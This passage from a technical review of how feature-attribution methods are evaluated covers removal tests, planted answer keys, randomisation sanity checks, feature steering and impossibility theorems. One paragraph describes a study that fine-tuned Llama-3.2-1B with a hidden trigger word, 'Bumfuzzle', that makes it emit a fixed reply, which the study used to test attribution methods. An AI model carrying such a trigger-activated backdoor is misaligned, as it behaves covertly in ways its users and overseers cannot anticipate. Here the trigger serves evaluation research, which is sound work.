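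| One random rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

ROAR rates the rectangle as a far better attribution, probably because a model can largely infer the colour of a single missing pixel from its neighbours, while removing a rectangle removes the neighbours too.

Blurring an attribution map makes its mask more like a block. Song and colleagues compared blurred and original maps in 81 combinations of data set, map and share of features removed. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of them and the ROAD result in 78. Even among unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the data set and the share removed.

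Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, so Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score does not prove that an attribution is more informative. They are right, but blurring may still improve a ranking by averaging out noise between neighbouring pixels. The random rectangles are stronger evidence against the test, because they contain no information about the model for blurring to reveal. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth the maps are alongside their scores.

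### F-Fidelity fine-tunes on random masks

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) replaces ROAR's many training runs with a single round of fine-tuning, in which a copy of the classifier trains on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share $\beta$ of each input. The choice of parts does not depend on any attribution, so it cannot reveal an attribution's results to the model, and the same copy can be used to test every attribution method.

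The test then removes a random subset of the highest-scoring features and measures the average loss of accuracy. It never removes more than a share $\beta$ of all the features. Suppose an image has 100 patches, $\beta$ is 10 per cent, and the test is set to remove half of the top-scoring patches. It removes five of the top 10, but only ten of the top 60, because removing 30 would exceed the cap. A companion test removes low-scoring features in the same way.

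To find out whether the test works, Zheng and colleagues took an established attribution method and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of its output with noise. The version with less noise should always rank higher. They then computed the correlation between this expected order and the result of removing high-scoring features. A value of −1 means a perfect ranking and +1 a completely reversed one:

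| Images and attribution method | Plain removal | ROAR | Random partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and GradCAM produces coarse, smooth maps from a late layer. ROAR ranked the noisiest versions of GradCAM highest on both data sets. Random partial removal without fine-tuning was perfect in three of the four rows, so fine-tuning mattered only in the hardest case, where it improved the result but did not make it perfect. For a sentiment classifier tested on short film reviews, even plain removal gave the correct order.

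The results are encouraging but, like Chan and colleagues' diagnosticity, they do not show whether a test can distinguish between two good methods. F-Fidelity also evaluates a fine-tuned copy instead of the original model. The copy is probably closer to the original than a model trained from scratch, but it may have learned to use features that the original ignores. The test masks may also still be unfamiliar to the copy, because high-scoring patches tend to cluster, while the random masks used in training are spread over the whole image.

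### Rewriting text instead of masking it

For text, a language model can replace important words with other words that fit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained such an editor to restore sentences with 5 to 50 per cent of their tokens masked, given each sentence's label. To test an attribution, they mask the 10 per cent of tokens it ranks highest and give the editor the opposite label. If the rewritten sentence does not change the classifier's prediction, they mask another 10 per cent, up to a limit of 50. An attribution scores well if few tokens have to change.

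They counted a text as out-of-distribution if the classifier's language model found it less probable than 99 per cent of the original sentences. The classifier was Gemma-2b, in one version fine-tuned for the task and one trained to follow instructions in general. The ranges cover three attribution methods:

| Replacement for the important tokens | Fine-tuned version | Instruction-following version |
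|---|---|---|
| Words chosen by one of three editors | 0.4–2% | 1–11% |
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.3–2% | 20–81% |
| A mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Original text, with attention to the tokens blocked | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |

The low figures for the fine-tuned version could mean that its probabilities no longer change in response to odd text, a known effect of fine-tuning. But for this version, the attribution methods also ranked similarly under all the replacements, which suggests that the type of replacement did little harm. For the instruction-following version, only the editors produced consistent rankings.

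On film-review sentences, with the fine-tuned version and one of the editors, attributions based on gradient size required masking 34 per cent of the tokens on average, compared with 44 per cent for KernelSHAP, 46 for Integrated Gradients and 45 for random scores. Integrated Gradients used only five points along its path, far fewer than usual, so estimation error may explain its result. KernelSHAP may have the same problem. A poor score in such a test does not show that Shapley values are unfaithful unless the estimates have been checked first.

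The editor also affects the result, because a good one can reverse the meaning of a sentence by writing "hardly" into almost any gap, whether or not the classifier relied on the original word. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, who tested only classification, warn that an editor may exploit the classifier's shortcuts.

More recent work applies the same idea to other kinds of input. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, study models that flag crimes and accidents in surveillance video. They describe each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, delete part of the graph, and have a generative model produce new video features from the rest, leaving the detectors unchanged.

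Two of their precautions would improve any removal test. First, they compare each deletion with a random deletion of the same number of items. Removing the chains that lead to outcomes changed the scores of all six detectors far more than random removal did, although both altered the features by about the same amount. Second, they train the generator only to reconstruct features. When they also trained it to make the altered versions differ, the detectors' responses depended on the size of the alteration instead of its content.

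### Removing the same amount for every method

Comparisons are also unfair if one attribution method causes more damage than another. Soft removal has this fault, as the previous section described, because a word's score sets its probability of being kept. On film reviews, Huang and Chan found that random scores kept 80 words on average, while four gradient methods kept 18 to 21. Random scores therefore got a better sufficiency result than all four, 0.13 against 0.09.

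Their correction raises the scores $s_1,\dots,s_m$ of a text's $m$ words to a power $a$, chosen so that

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\,a}=\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the expected share of words that the sufficiency test keeps, or that the comprehensiveness test removes. All methods use the same $\pi$, though the power differs between them. Huang and Chan repeat the test for $\pi$ from 5 to 95 per cent and average the results.

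Random scores then came last on sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral, as they should, but they still beat some established methods on comprehensiveness. On short film reviews with Llama, most methods had an advantage in sufficiency only when the test kept 50 to 65 per cent of the words. Huang and Chan leave open whether the attributions are wrong or the model needs more context to work properly.

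The correction equalises the amount of damage but doesn't prevent it. Soft removal sets word vectors to zero, which never happens in ordinary text. Comprehensiveness is scaled so that 1 is the change in output when every vector is zero. For one of the two models, on a set of yes-or-no questions, the average was between 1.6 and 2.4 for every method, so removing part of the text changed the output more, on average, than removing all of it. Removing a word such as "not" could legitimately have this effect, but random removal also reached 1.9, which suggests that the model was partly confused.

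Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, has the best average comprehensiveness for that model, but it would fall behind three other methods if the yes-or-no questions were excluded.

### Training the model to expect masks

A developer can make masked inputs familiar to a model by including them in training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa on both complete and partly masked texts. Performance did not fall on any of 16 data sets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked texts were no longer out-of-distribution. Removal tests can then use the same model that makes the predictions instead of a retrained copy.

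Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend this to pretraining. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns to reconstruct texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. To score an input token, they replace it with the mask and measure the change in the output's logit. For an attribution to be faithful, they require that its scores predict the effects of changes to the input and that training covered those changes. Mask training meets only the second requirement, because single-token scores can still fail to predict the effect of masking several tokens together.

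Steerling-8B scores within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. The models also differ in design and data, so this gap does not show how much mask training lowers performance. Steerling-8B includes a module that links outputs to human concepts and takes up 4 per cent of its parameters. In smaller experiments, adding the module caused a small loss of efficiency that did not grow with scale. Attribution to input tokens needs only the masks, so the loss from mask training alone may be smaller.

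Training a model with masks also changes what removal measures. The model learns to infer missing words from the context. If it does this perfectly, its output for a masked text is the average over all texts that fit the remaining words, which is the conditional value function. In Janzing's example, a model trained with masks would learn to use $x_2$ whenever $x_1$ is missing. Removal would then correctly give $x_2$ credit, but this is a different model from the one that used only $x_1$.

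Mask training does not help test attributions for a model that is already in use. Its owner can fine-tune a copy, but the test then applies only to the copy. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same accuracy can have contradictory attributions, so the results may not apply to the original. A customer who can reach the model only through a paid service usually cannot retrain it.

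An analyst can repeat the test with several fills for the removed features and, for text, with natural rewrites. For images, the analyst can also move the same mask to another part of the picture. This is a better control than masking scattered random pixels because the hole keeps its size and shape. If masking the high-scoring region changes the output far more than masking the other region under every fill, the holes themselves are unlikely to explain the difference.

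## What can be learned from planted answers, randomised models and internal interventions?

Removal tests rely on a model's response to altered inputs because nobody has a correct attribution to compare with. Researchers can sometimes plant a known answer instead. They generate data in which only certain features determine the label, train a network on that data, and check whether an attribution method credits those features.

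Planted features determine the labels in the data, but a network may learn to predict those labels from other inputs, and an attribution should describe what the network uses. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) pasted geometric shapes and dinosaurs onto textured backgrounds and trained networks to name the object. When every object appeared equally often on every background, three gradient-based methods placed 94 to 96 per cent of a convolutional network's attribution on the object. When some objects appeared more often on particular backgrounds, the share fell to between 50 and 53 per cent. The network's accuracy rose from 86 to 93 per cent, so it had probably learned to use the background. If so, the methods correctly gave the background some of the attribution, and a test that treated the object as the correct answer would have wrongly marked them down.

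For a vision transformer, only about 70 per cent of the attribution fell on the object, even with balanced backgrounds. These data can't show whether the attributions were poor or the transformer really used the background.

With tabular data, too, a network may use features that the answer key marks as irrelevant. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tests attribution methods on generated data with 20 features, of which five or six determine the class. The answer key is based on the formula that generated the data, but noise was added before the labels were assigned. On the two non-linear tasks, the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on their training data, including the noisy labels. They had therefore memorised some of the noise, and may have used the irrelevant features to do so. On one task, Katakam's method, which filters out weak directions in the gradients, gave 24 per cent of the credit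 to irrelevant features, compared with 41 per cent for SHAP. The new method scores clearly better against the answer key, but part of SHAP's 41 per cent may accurately describe the network.

### Networks built by hand

Lee and colleagues close the gap between data and model by setting some networks' weights by hand, so that they know exactly what each network computes. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour. In the interaction task, a yes-or-no feature $c$ changes the weight of a numerical feature $x$. In the conflict task, one feature cancels the effect of another. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the mean squared error against the answer key, averaged over five runs:

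| Method | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME with LASSO | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

The answer key depends on the order in which features are set to zero. Suppose the weight of $x$ is 1 when $c=0$ and 3 when $c=1$, and both features are 1, so the output is 3. The key sets $x$ to zero first, which lowers the output from 3 to 0, and then sets $c$ to zero, which changes nothing, so it gives 3 to $x$ and 0 to $c$. Removing $c$ first would give 2 to $c$ and 1 to $x$. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives 2 to $x$ and 1 to $c$, so exact Shapley values would have a mean squared error of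 1 in this example. The key for the conflict task uses the opposite order and removes the cancelling feature first. Part of a Shapley method's error can therefore come from dividing an interaction between features differently from the key.

KernelSHAP had larger errors than permutation sampling. The difference is most likely estimation error, because both methods estimate the same Shapley values when they use the same baseline. Both had an error of zero on a purely additive hand-built network, where sampling is easy.

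The hand-built networks are most useful for finding faults. In one of them, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. The version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used software library, gave them a mean squared attribution of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this error to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong place, whereas a removal test on a real model would have shown only that DeepLIFT did badly. When they corrected the step, the error fell to zero.

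### Answer keys taken from the model's own responses

Researchers can also train a network normally and then measure what it uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images made from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The answer key scores each part by how much the model's output falls when that part is missing. Training includes birds with missing parts, so these inputs are familiar to the network. The key remains valid even if the network is inaccurate, because it describes what the network actually does.

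The team turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and the silhouettes into time series that trace the distance from the bird's centre to its outline. A separate task used tables with three features. They tested nine methods, six of which appear below. The score is the overlap with the key, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (absolute value) | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
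| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

The plain gradient's near-perfect result on tables mostly reflects how the key is computed. The key records how much the output changes when each feature is lowered by one hundredth of its range. For a step that small, the change is almost exactly proportional to the slope, which is what the gradient measures. KernelSHAP instead measures the effect of setting features to zero. A lack of samples is unlikely to explain its score, since it drew 25 samples and three features have only eight coalitions.

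For birds, the answer key is built by removing one part at a time from the complete image. It therefore contains leave-one-out scores, so exact Shapley values can be marked partly wrong when parts interact. This is a removal test with much cleaner removals than usual, and it defines importance the same way other removal tests do.

The choice of score also affects how the methods rank. On silhouettes, LIME came last on overlap but first on a measure of whether important pixels outrank random ones. It scored 0.93 on that measure, where chance is 0.5, while the gradient methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56. LIME worked on image segments that separate the bird from the background, so it found the bird easily but divided the credit poorly among its parts.

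### Shapes on uninformative backgrounds

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) used planted answers to check the tests used to evaluate attributions. Their images show one of six shapes (circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty) on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the test images use new ones, so the background can't help to predict the class. Four networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy, so it is reasonable to assume that they relied on the shapes.

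The researchers ran ten attribution methods on each network, measured how similar each map was to the outline of the shape, and checked how closely each evaluation metric agreed with that similarity. Average Drop, a popular metric that measures how much the network's confidence falls when it is given only the highlighted parts of an image, agreed least. A map that highlights the entire image gets a perfect score. ROAD, from the previous section, agreed more closely, and a new metric called ARCC agreed most closely. ARCC combines ROAD with a measure of the map's stability and a penalty for highlighting too much.

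Even here, the key shows only that the network used the shape, not which part of it. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner. A correct map that gives equal credit to a tenth of the shape's pixels and none elsewhere has a cosine similarity of only $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$ to the full shape. The comparison therefore gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object.

### Do the rankings carry over to large models?

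The evidence so far suggests that a method's ranking on planted answers may not carry over to trained networks or real data. In the XAI-Units conflict task, LIME with LASSO beat Integrated Gradients on the hand-built networks but lost to it on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, which leaves more of the gradient intact. The trained networks also fitted the data imperfectly, so the planted answers may describe them less accurately. Katakam's method had the highest rank correlation with the planted answers on all three artificial tasks, but came last of five in a retraining test on real census data. That test averages attributions into one ranking for the whole data set, and all five methods scored close together, so it is only weak evidence that the ranking does not carry over.

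In a more realistic case, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". One version was heavily trained, and its accuracy on school mathematics dropped from about 50 to 8 per cent. In that version, removing one word at a time gave the trigger all the positive credit, a score of 1.00. Permutation sampling scored 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. In a milder version that kept its mathematical ability, the five methods ranked in the same order, but the highest score was 0.08.

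The ranking held after this change but the scores fell sharply, so a good result on the damaged model would have been a poor predictor of the result on the working one. Using a single trigger word also favours leave-one-out, which would give almost no credit to either copy if the prompt contained the trigger twice.

Planted tasks are more useful for ruling out bad methods than for choosing good ones. A method that fails on a network with ten inputs and a known formula is unlikely to do better on a model with billions of parameters, provided that the planted answer measures what the method is meant to estimate. For a particular large model, the closest substitute for a known formula is a cue planted in a copy of that model. But most real predictions depend on many weak cues at once, for which no correct attributions are known.

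### Randomising the model

A different kind of test needs no answer key. If an attribution describes a model, it should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two versions:

- **Weight randomisation** replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compares the new attributions with the original ones.
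- **Label randomisation** shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised them. Its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. Its attributions should differ from those of a network with the same design that was trained on the correct labels.

The tests were run on a large photograph classifier and on small networks for handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even after all the weights were randomised. An edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures.

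For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. *A Note about* (2018), a reply defending Integrated Gradients, notes the use of absolute values in the original comparison.

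Suppose 80 per cent of an image's pixels are black, and a method multiplies each pixel's brightness by a gradient, so black pixels score zero for every network. If the remaining scores from two networks are unrelated and equally likely to be positive or negative, the rank correlation between the two maps is 0.98 if signs are ignored and 0 if they are kept. Exact Shapley values with a black baseline also give every black pixel zero under every network, because replacing black with black changes nothing. A high correlation between absolute scores therefore doesn't show that a method ignores the model.

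### Why passing is not enough

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. It isn't sufficient, because a program that returned new random numbers on every call would pass, as would a method that gave every feature the correct score with the wrong sign.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that noise does more than pass. Adebayo and colleagues had also compared maps with a structural similarity index, which contains the factor

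$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise maps have zero covariance, so their similarity is close to its minimum, and a method that outputs only noise gets one of the best possible results. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do so well in this test.

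A faithful map should also stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake behind a fisherman, the upper layers can't either, so the lake should get no credit before or after the randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, Binder and colleagues found that the outputs before and after randomising one layer were still clearly correlated. A faithful method should therefore give similar attributions before and after as well.

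In a removal test with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat three gradient methods that do better in randomisation tests. This isn't enough to restore confidence in Guided Backpropagation, since removal tests tend to favour smooth maps, but it does show that nobody should rank methods by how much their maps change when the model is randomised.

Whether a method passes a randomisation test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, because their maps highlighted the relevant object for a trained network and looked different for a random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified during backpropagation,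 including DeepLIFT and its SHAP version, is sensitive to randomised weights.

A sensible version of the randomisation test randomises the whole network, keeps the signs of the attributions, and includes a map of pure noise as a control. A method that returns the same map after the network is randomised can't help debug the model.

### Why human-marked evidence tests plausibility

People can also supply the reference answers, by outlining an object or marking the words that justify a label. Their marks show what a person would use for the task, which may not be what the model uses. If a model relies on the hospital's label on an X-ray, as in the earlier example, a map that correctly highlights that label will score badly against a radiologist's marks. Domeniconi and colleagues warn of the same problem, and Katakam calls judging attributions by expert opinion circular.

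The randomisation tests show the opposite error. When Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on digits with shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. The resulting map would match a human outline of the digit well, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Human marks can test an attribution's faithfulness only when there is separate evidence that the model relies on the marked region, as with the shapes on uninformative backgrounds. Once an attribution has passed other tests, a mismatch with human marks suggests that the model is using the wrong evidence, not that the attribution is inaccurate.

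### Steering features inside a language model

The tests so far change a model's inputs or replace its weights. Researchers can also change its activations, the values it computes between input and output. Sparse autoencoders describe these activations as combinations of learned patterns, which researchers also call features. Steering a feature means strengthening or weakening its pattern while the model runs.

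Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP scores with the effects of steering. They took 32,768 autoencoder features from the middle of GPT-2 Small and trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict from them whether a film review is positive. They used SHAP to attribute each classifier's output to these features. The main comparison covers the 116 features that had a non-zero coefficient in the linear classifier and were active in at least 5 per cent of sentences.

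They then strengthened one feature at a time in GPT-2 and recorded the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations with this change. Importance compares absolute sizes, and direction includes the signs:

| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |
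| Coefficients of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP's correlations for importance are statistically significant but weak, and those for direction are not significant. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random sets of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than any of them agreed with steering, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that they are faithful.

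The missing agreement on direction has a simpler explanation than a failure of SHAP, at least for the linear classifier. The study averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For a linear classifier, this average is

$$w_j\,(\bar a_j-\mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's coefficient, $\bar a_j$ is its mean activation in those sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling noise, and its sign is close to a coin toss.

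Steering also measures the effect of changing a feature's activation, whereas a SHAP value compares the current activation with the average. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2 and an average activation of 0.5, but is inactive in a particular sentence. Its SHAP value is −1 because its absence lowers the classifier's output. Strengthening the feature would raise the output, so the SHAP value and the steering effect correctly have opposite signs. This may be why the plain coefficients, which describe the effect of an increase, predicted the direction of steering better.

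A fairer comparison is to take one sentence at a time and switch off features that are active in it. When this was done for 100 sentences, the direction correlations were positive, but only 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network.

### Is steering a fair standard?

Steering has the clear advantage of showing how a feature affects the model's own output. But SHAP explained a classifier, while the steering effects were measured in GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately to test whether the SHAP scores are informative about the language model. The low correlations may therefore mean that SHAP described the classifier correctly and that the classifier uses the features differently from GPT-2.

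Steering can also push activations into combinations that never occur naturally, which creates an out-of-distribution problem inside the model. The result depends on the strength of the steering and on the words chosen to measure sentiment. Xie and Al-Moubayed checked their two words by editing 100 sentences of each kind. The preference moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of cases after they deleted the only sentiment word, and in 70 per cent after they added one. These rates are better than chance, but they show that the standard used to judge attributions is itself quite noisy.

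The same edits gave a partial answer key, because an edit's effect must come through the features whose activation changed. SHAP scored a changed feature above an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time after an insertion, but only 52 per cent after a deletion, where chance would give 50 per cent. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

A closer comparison would be to compute Shapley values for GPT-2's own preference between the two words, with the autoencoder's features as the players, and compare them with the effects of intervening on the same features. Even exact Shapley values may not match the effects of steering, because changing one feature and leaving the rest alone resembles leave-one-out. Switching off groups of features together would be a fairer test of how the scores divide the interactions between features.

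## What do the impossibility results rule out?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients do not show how changing one feature would affect a model's output unless one knows more about the model. A high score for income does not by itself show that a slightly higher income would have helped a rejected loan applicant, and a score of zero does not by itself show that the model ignores the feature. Many people draw such conclusions because they read an attribution as if it described the effect of changing one feature, as steering does.

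### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Suppose a model has a single feature with a baseline of 0, and the input is 2. The efficiency axiom alone then determines the score, which has to be the output at 2 minus the output at 0. The table shows four such models, with straight lines between the listed points:

| Model | Output at 0 | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 | Score at 2 | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
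| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | output rises |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | output falls |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | none |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | output rises |

A, B and C have the same score but respond to a small increase in three different ways. A and D behave identically between 1 and 3, but A's score is 0.4 and D's is 0. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. This doesn't follow, because model D's score is 0 even though its input affects its output.

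The theorem extends the example to any number of features. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The proof goes as follows:

1. Choose any behaviour for feature $j$ near the input, such as a rising output.
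2. Consider models that depend only on $j$. By linearity and completeness, the other features score zero, and $j$ scores the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline.
3. Away from the input, bend the curve until that average has whatever value you like. The score can then take any value, while the behaviour near the input stays the same.
4. Build a rising model and a falling model in this way, with identical scores. A rule that looks only at the scores must treat them alike. If it answers "rising" with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ for the first model and $1-p$ for the second. These add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

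The argument applies only when the features are continuous, the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class of models is flexible enough to contain such bent lines. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't. In a linear model, dividing a feature's score by the feature's distance from a fixed baseline gives the slope exactly.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class, but scores could still be informative about the models people actually train.

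### Do trained networks behave this way?

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. Using 20 inputs from each data set, they tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature by up to 10 per cent of its range gives the higher output, and if the output responds strongly to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some tabular tasks. For single pixels, every method performed close to chance.

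The question about direction puts SHAP at a disadvantage even for the simplest models. In the test, a higher score counted as evidence that raising the feature raises the output. But, as with steering, a feature below its average can have a negative score even though raising it would raise the output. This problem can't arise when the baseline is every feature's minimum, and Integrated Gradients generally did better with that baseline than with the average. Part of the poor result may therefore come from how the signs were interpreted. The image results may also contain estimation error, since SHAP removed whole blocks of pixels and Integrated Gradients used only 20 steps.

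Wrong signs can also be common in simple models that were not designed to produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues consider curves such as $f(t)=at^2-t$ at the input $t=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score and the slope have opposite signs for about 31 per cent of these curves. With a fixed baseline of 0.9, which is close to the input, the signs differ for only about 1 per cent.

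### Asking the model directly

"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" recommends defining the task precisely and then querying the model. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether raising one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature does. The feature must then move by at least 0.01 for the output to change by 0.01, so if such a change occurs, the output differs from its original value on at least a fifth of the interval. Eleven random queries will hit that part with probability at least $1-0.8^{11}=0.91$, and five evenly spaced queries are certain to hit it.

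This takes fewer model calls than evaluating one random order of ten features, and it answers the auditor's question. But the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark and the same two thresholds, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries give a detection rate above 90 per cent.

### No ranking is faithful, stable and complete

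Another theorem concerns what happens when someone trains the model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value across a data set. They define three properties:

- **Faithful:** if one feature is more important than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
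- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair of features, without ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of scores.

One impossibility result shows that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable, and complete when features are collinear, meaning correlated with one another. Suppose income is more important than the debt ratio in one trained model and less important in another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

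The proof assumes only that training can produce two models in which the same two features rank in opposite orders, a premise Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. The proof applies to any measure of importance, not only Shapley values. The premise holds if the two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure doesn't favor either one, because every model then has an equally accurate counterpart with the features' roles swapped. Correlation alone isn't enough, because if one of two correlated features has a much stronger effect, it may rank first in every trained model. The paper's subtitle, which mentions only collinearity, is therefore too broad.

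Reversals are nevertheless common. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the data sets. They counted a pair of features as unstable if its order flipped at a rate of at least 10 per cent.

The proofs of 305 theorems and lemmas were checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step. The main theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Many of the numerical results also assume other axioms, such as that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it. When two features have a correlation of 0.9, these axioms imply that boosted trees split on the dominant feature 5.3 times as often as on the other. In an experiment with trees that each had one split, the ratio was 2.0. The Lean proofs guarantee that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real models. Checking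 the proofs in Lean also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the importance scores of many models trained with different random seeds, and reporting a tie where the averages don't separate two features. This gives up completeness. The number of models needed to get the order of two features right 95 per cent of the time is about

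$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference between their average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. If $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, 11 models are enough. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer data set, the formula gives about 120. If the features are truly interchangeable, no number is enough.

Averaging also changes what the ranking describes. A scientist who wants to know which measurements tend to predict a disease should prefer the average. But a rejected loan applicant was judged by one model, which an average over 25 others may misdescribe. The theorem allows a faithful and complete ranking for that one model, though the ranking may change if the model is retrained.

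Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity together limit what one can infer from attribution scores about a model's behaviour near the input. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly summarise this theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both.

### Unused features and impossible inputs

Other critics object to the value functions behind Shapley values. Janzing's two-feature model showed that conditional values can credit a feature that the model never uses. Interventional values avoid this, but they depend on outputs for inputs that cannot occur. Take the same data, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and each is 1 half of the time, and compare three models at the input (1, 1):

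| Model | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
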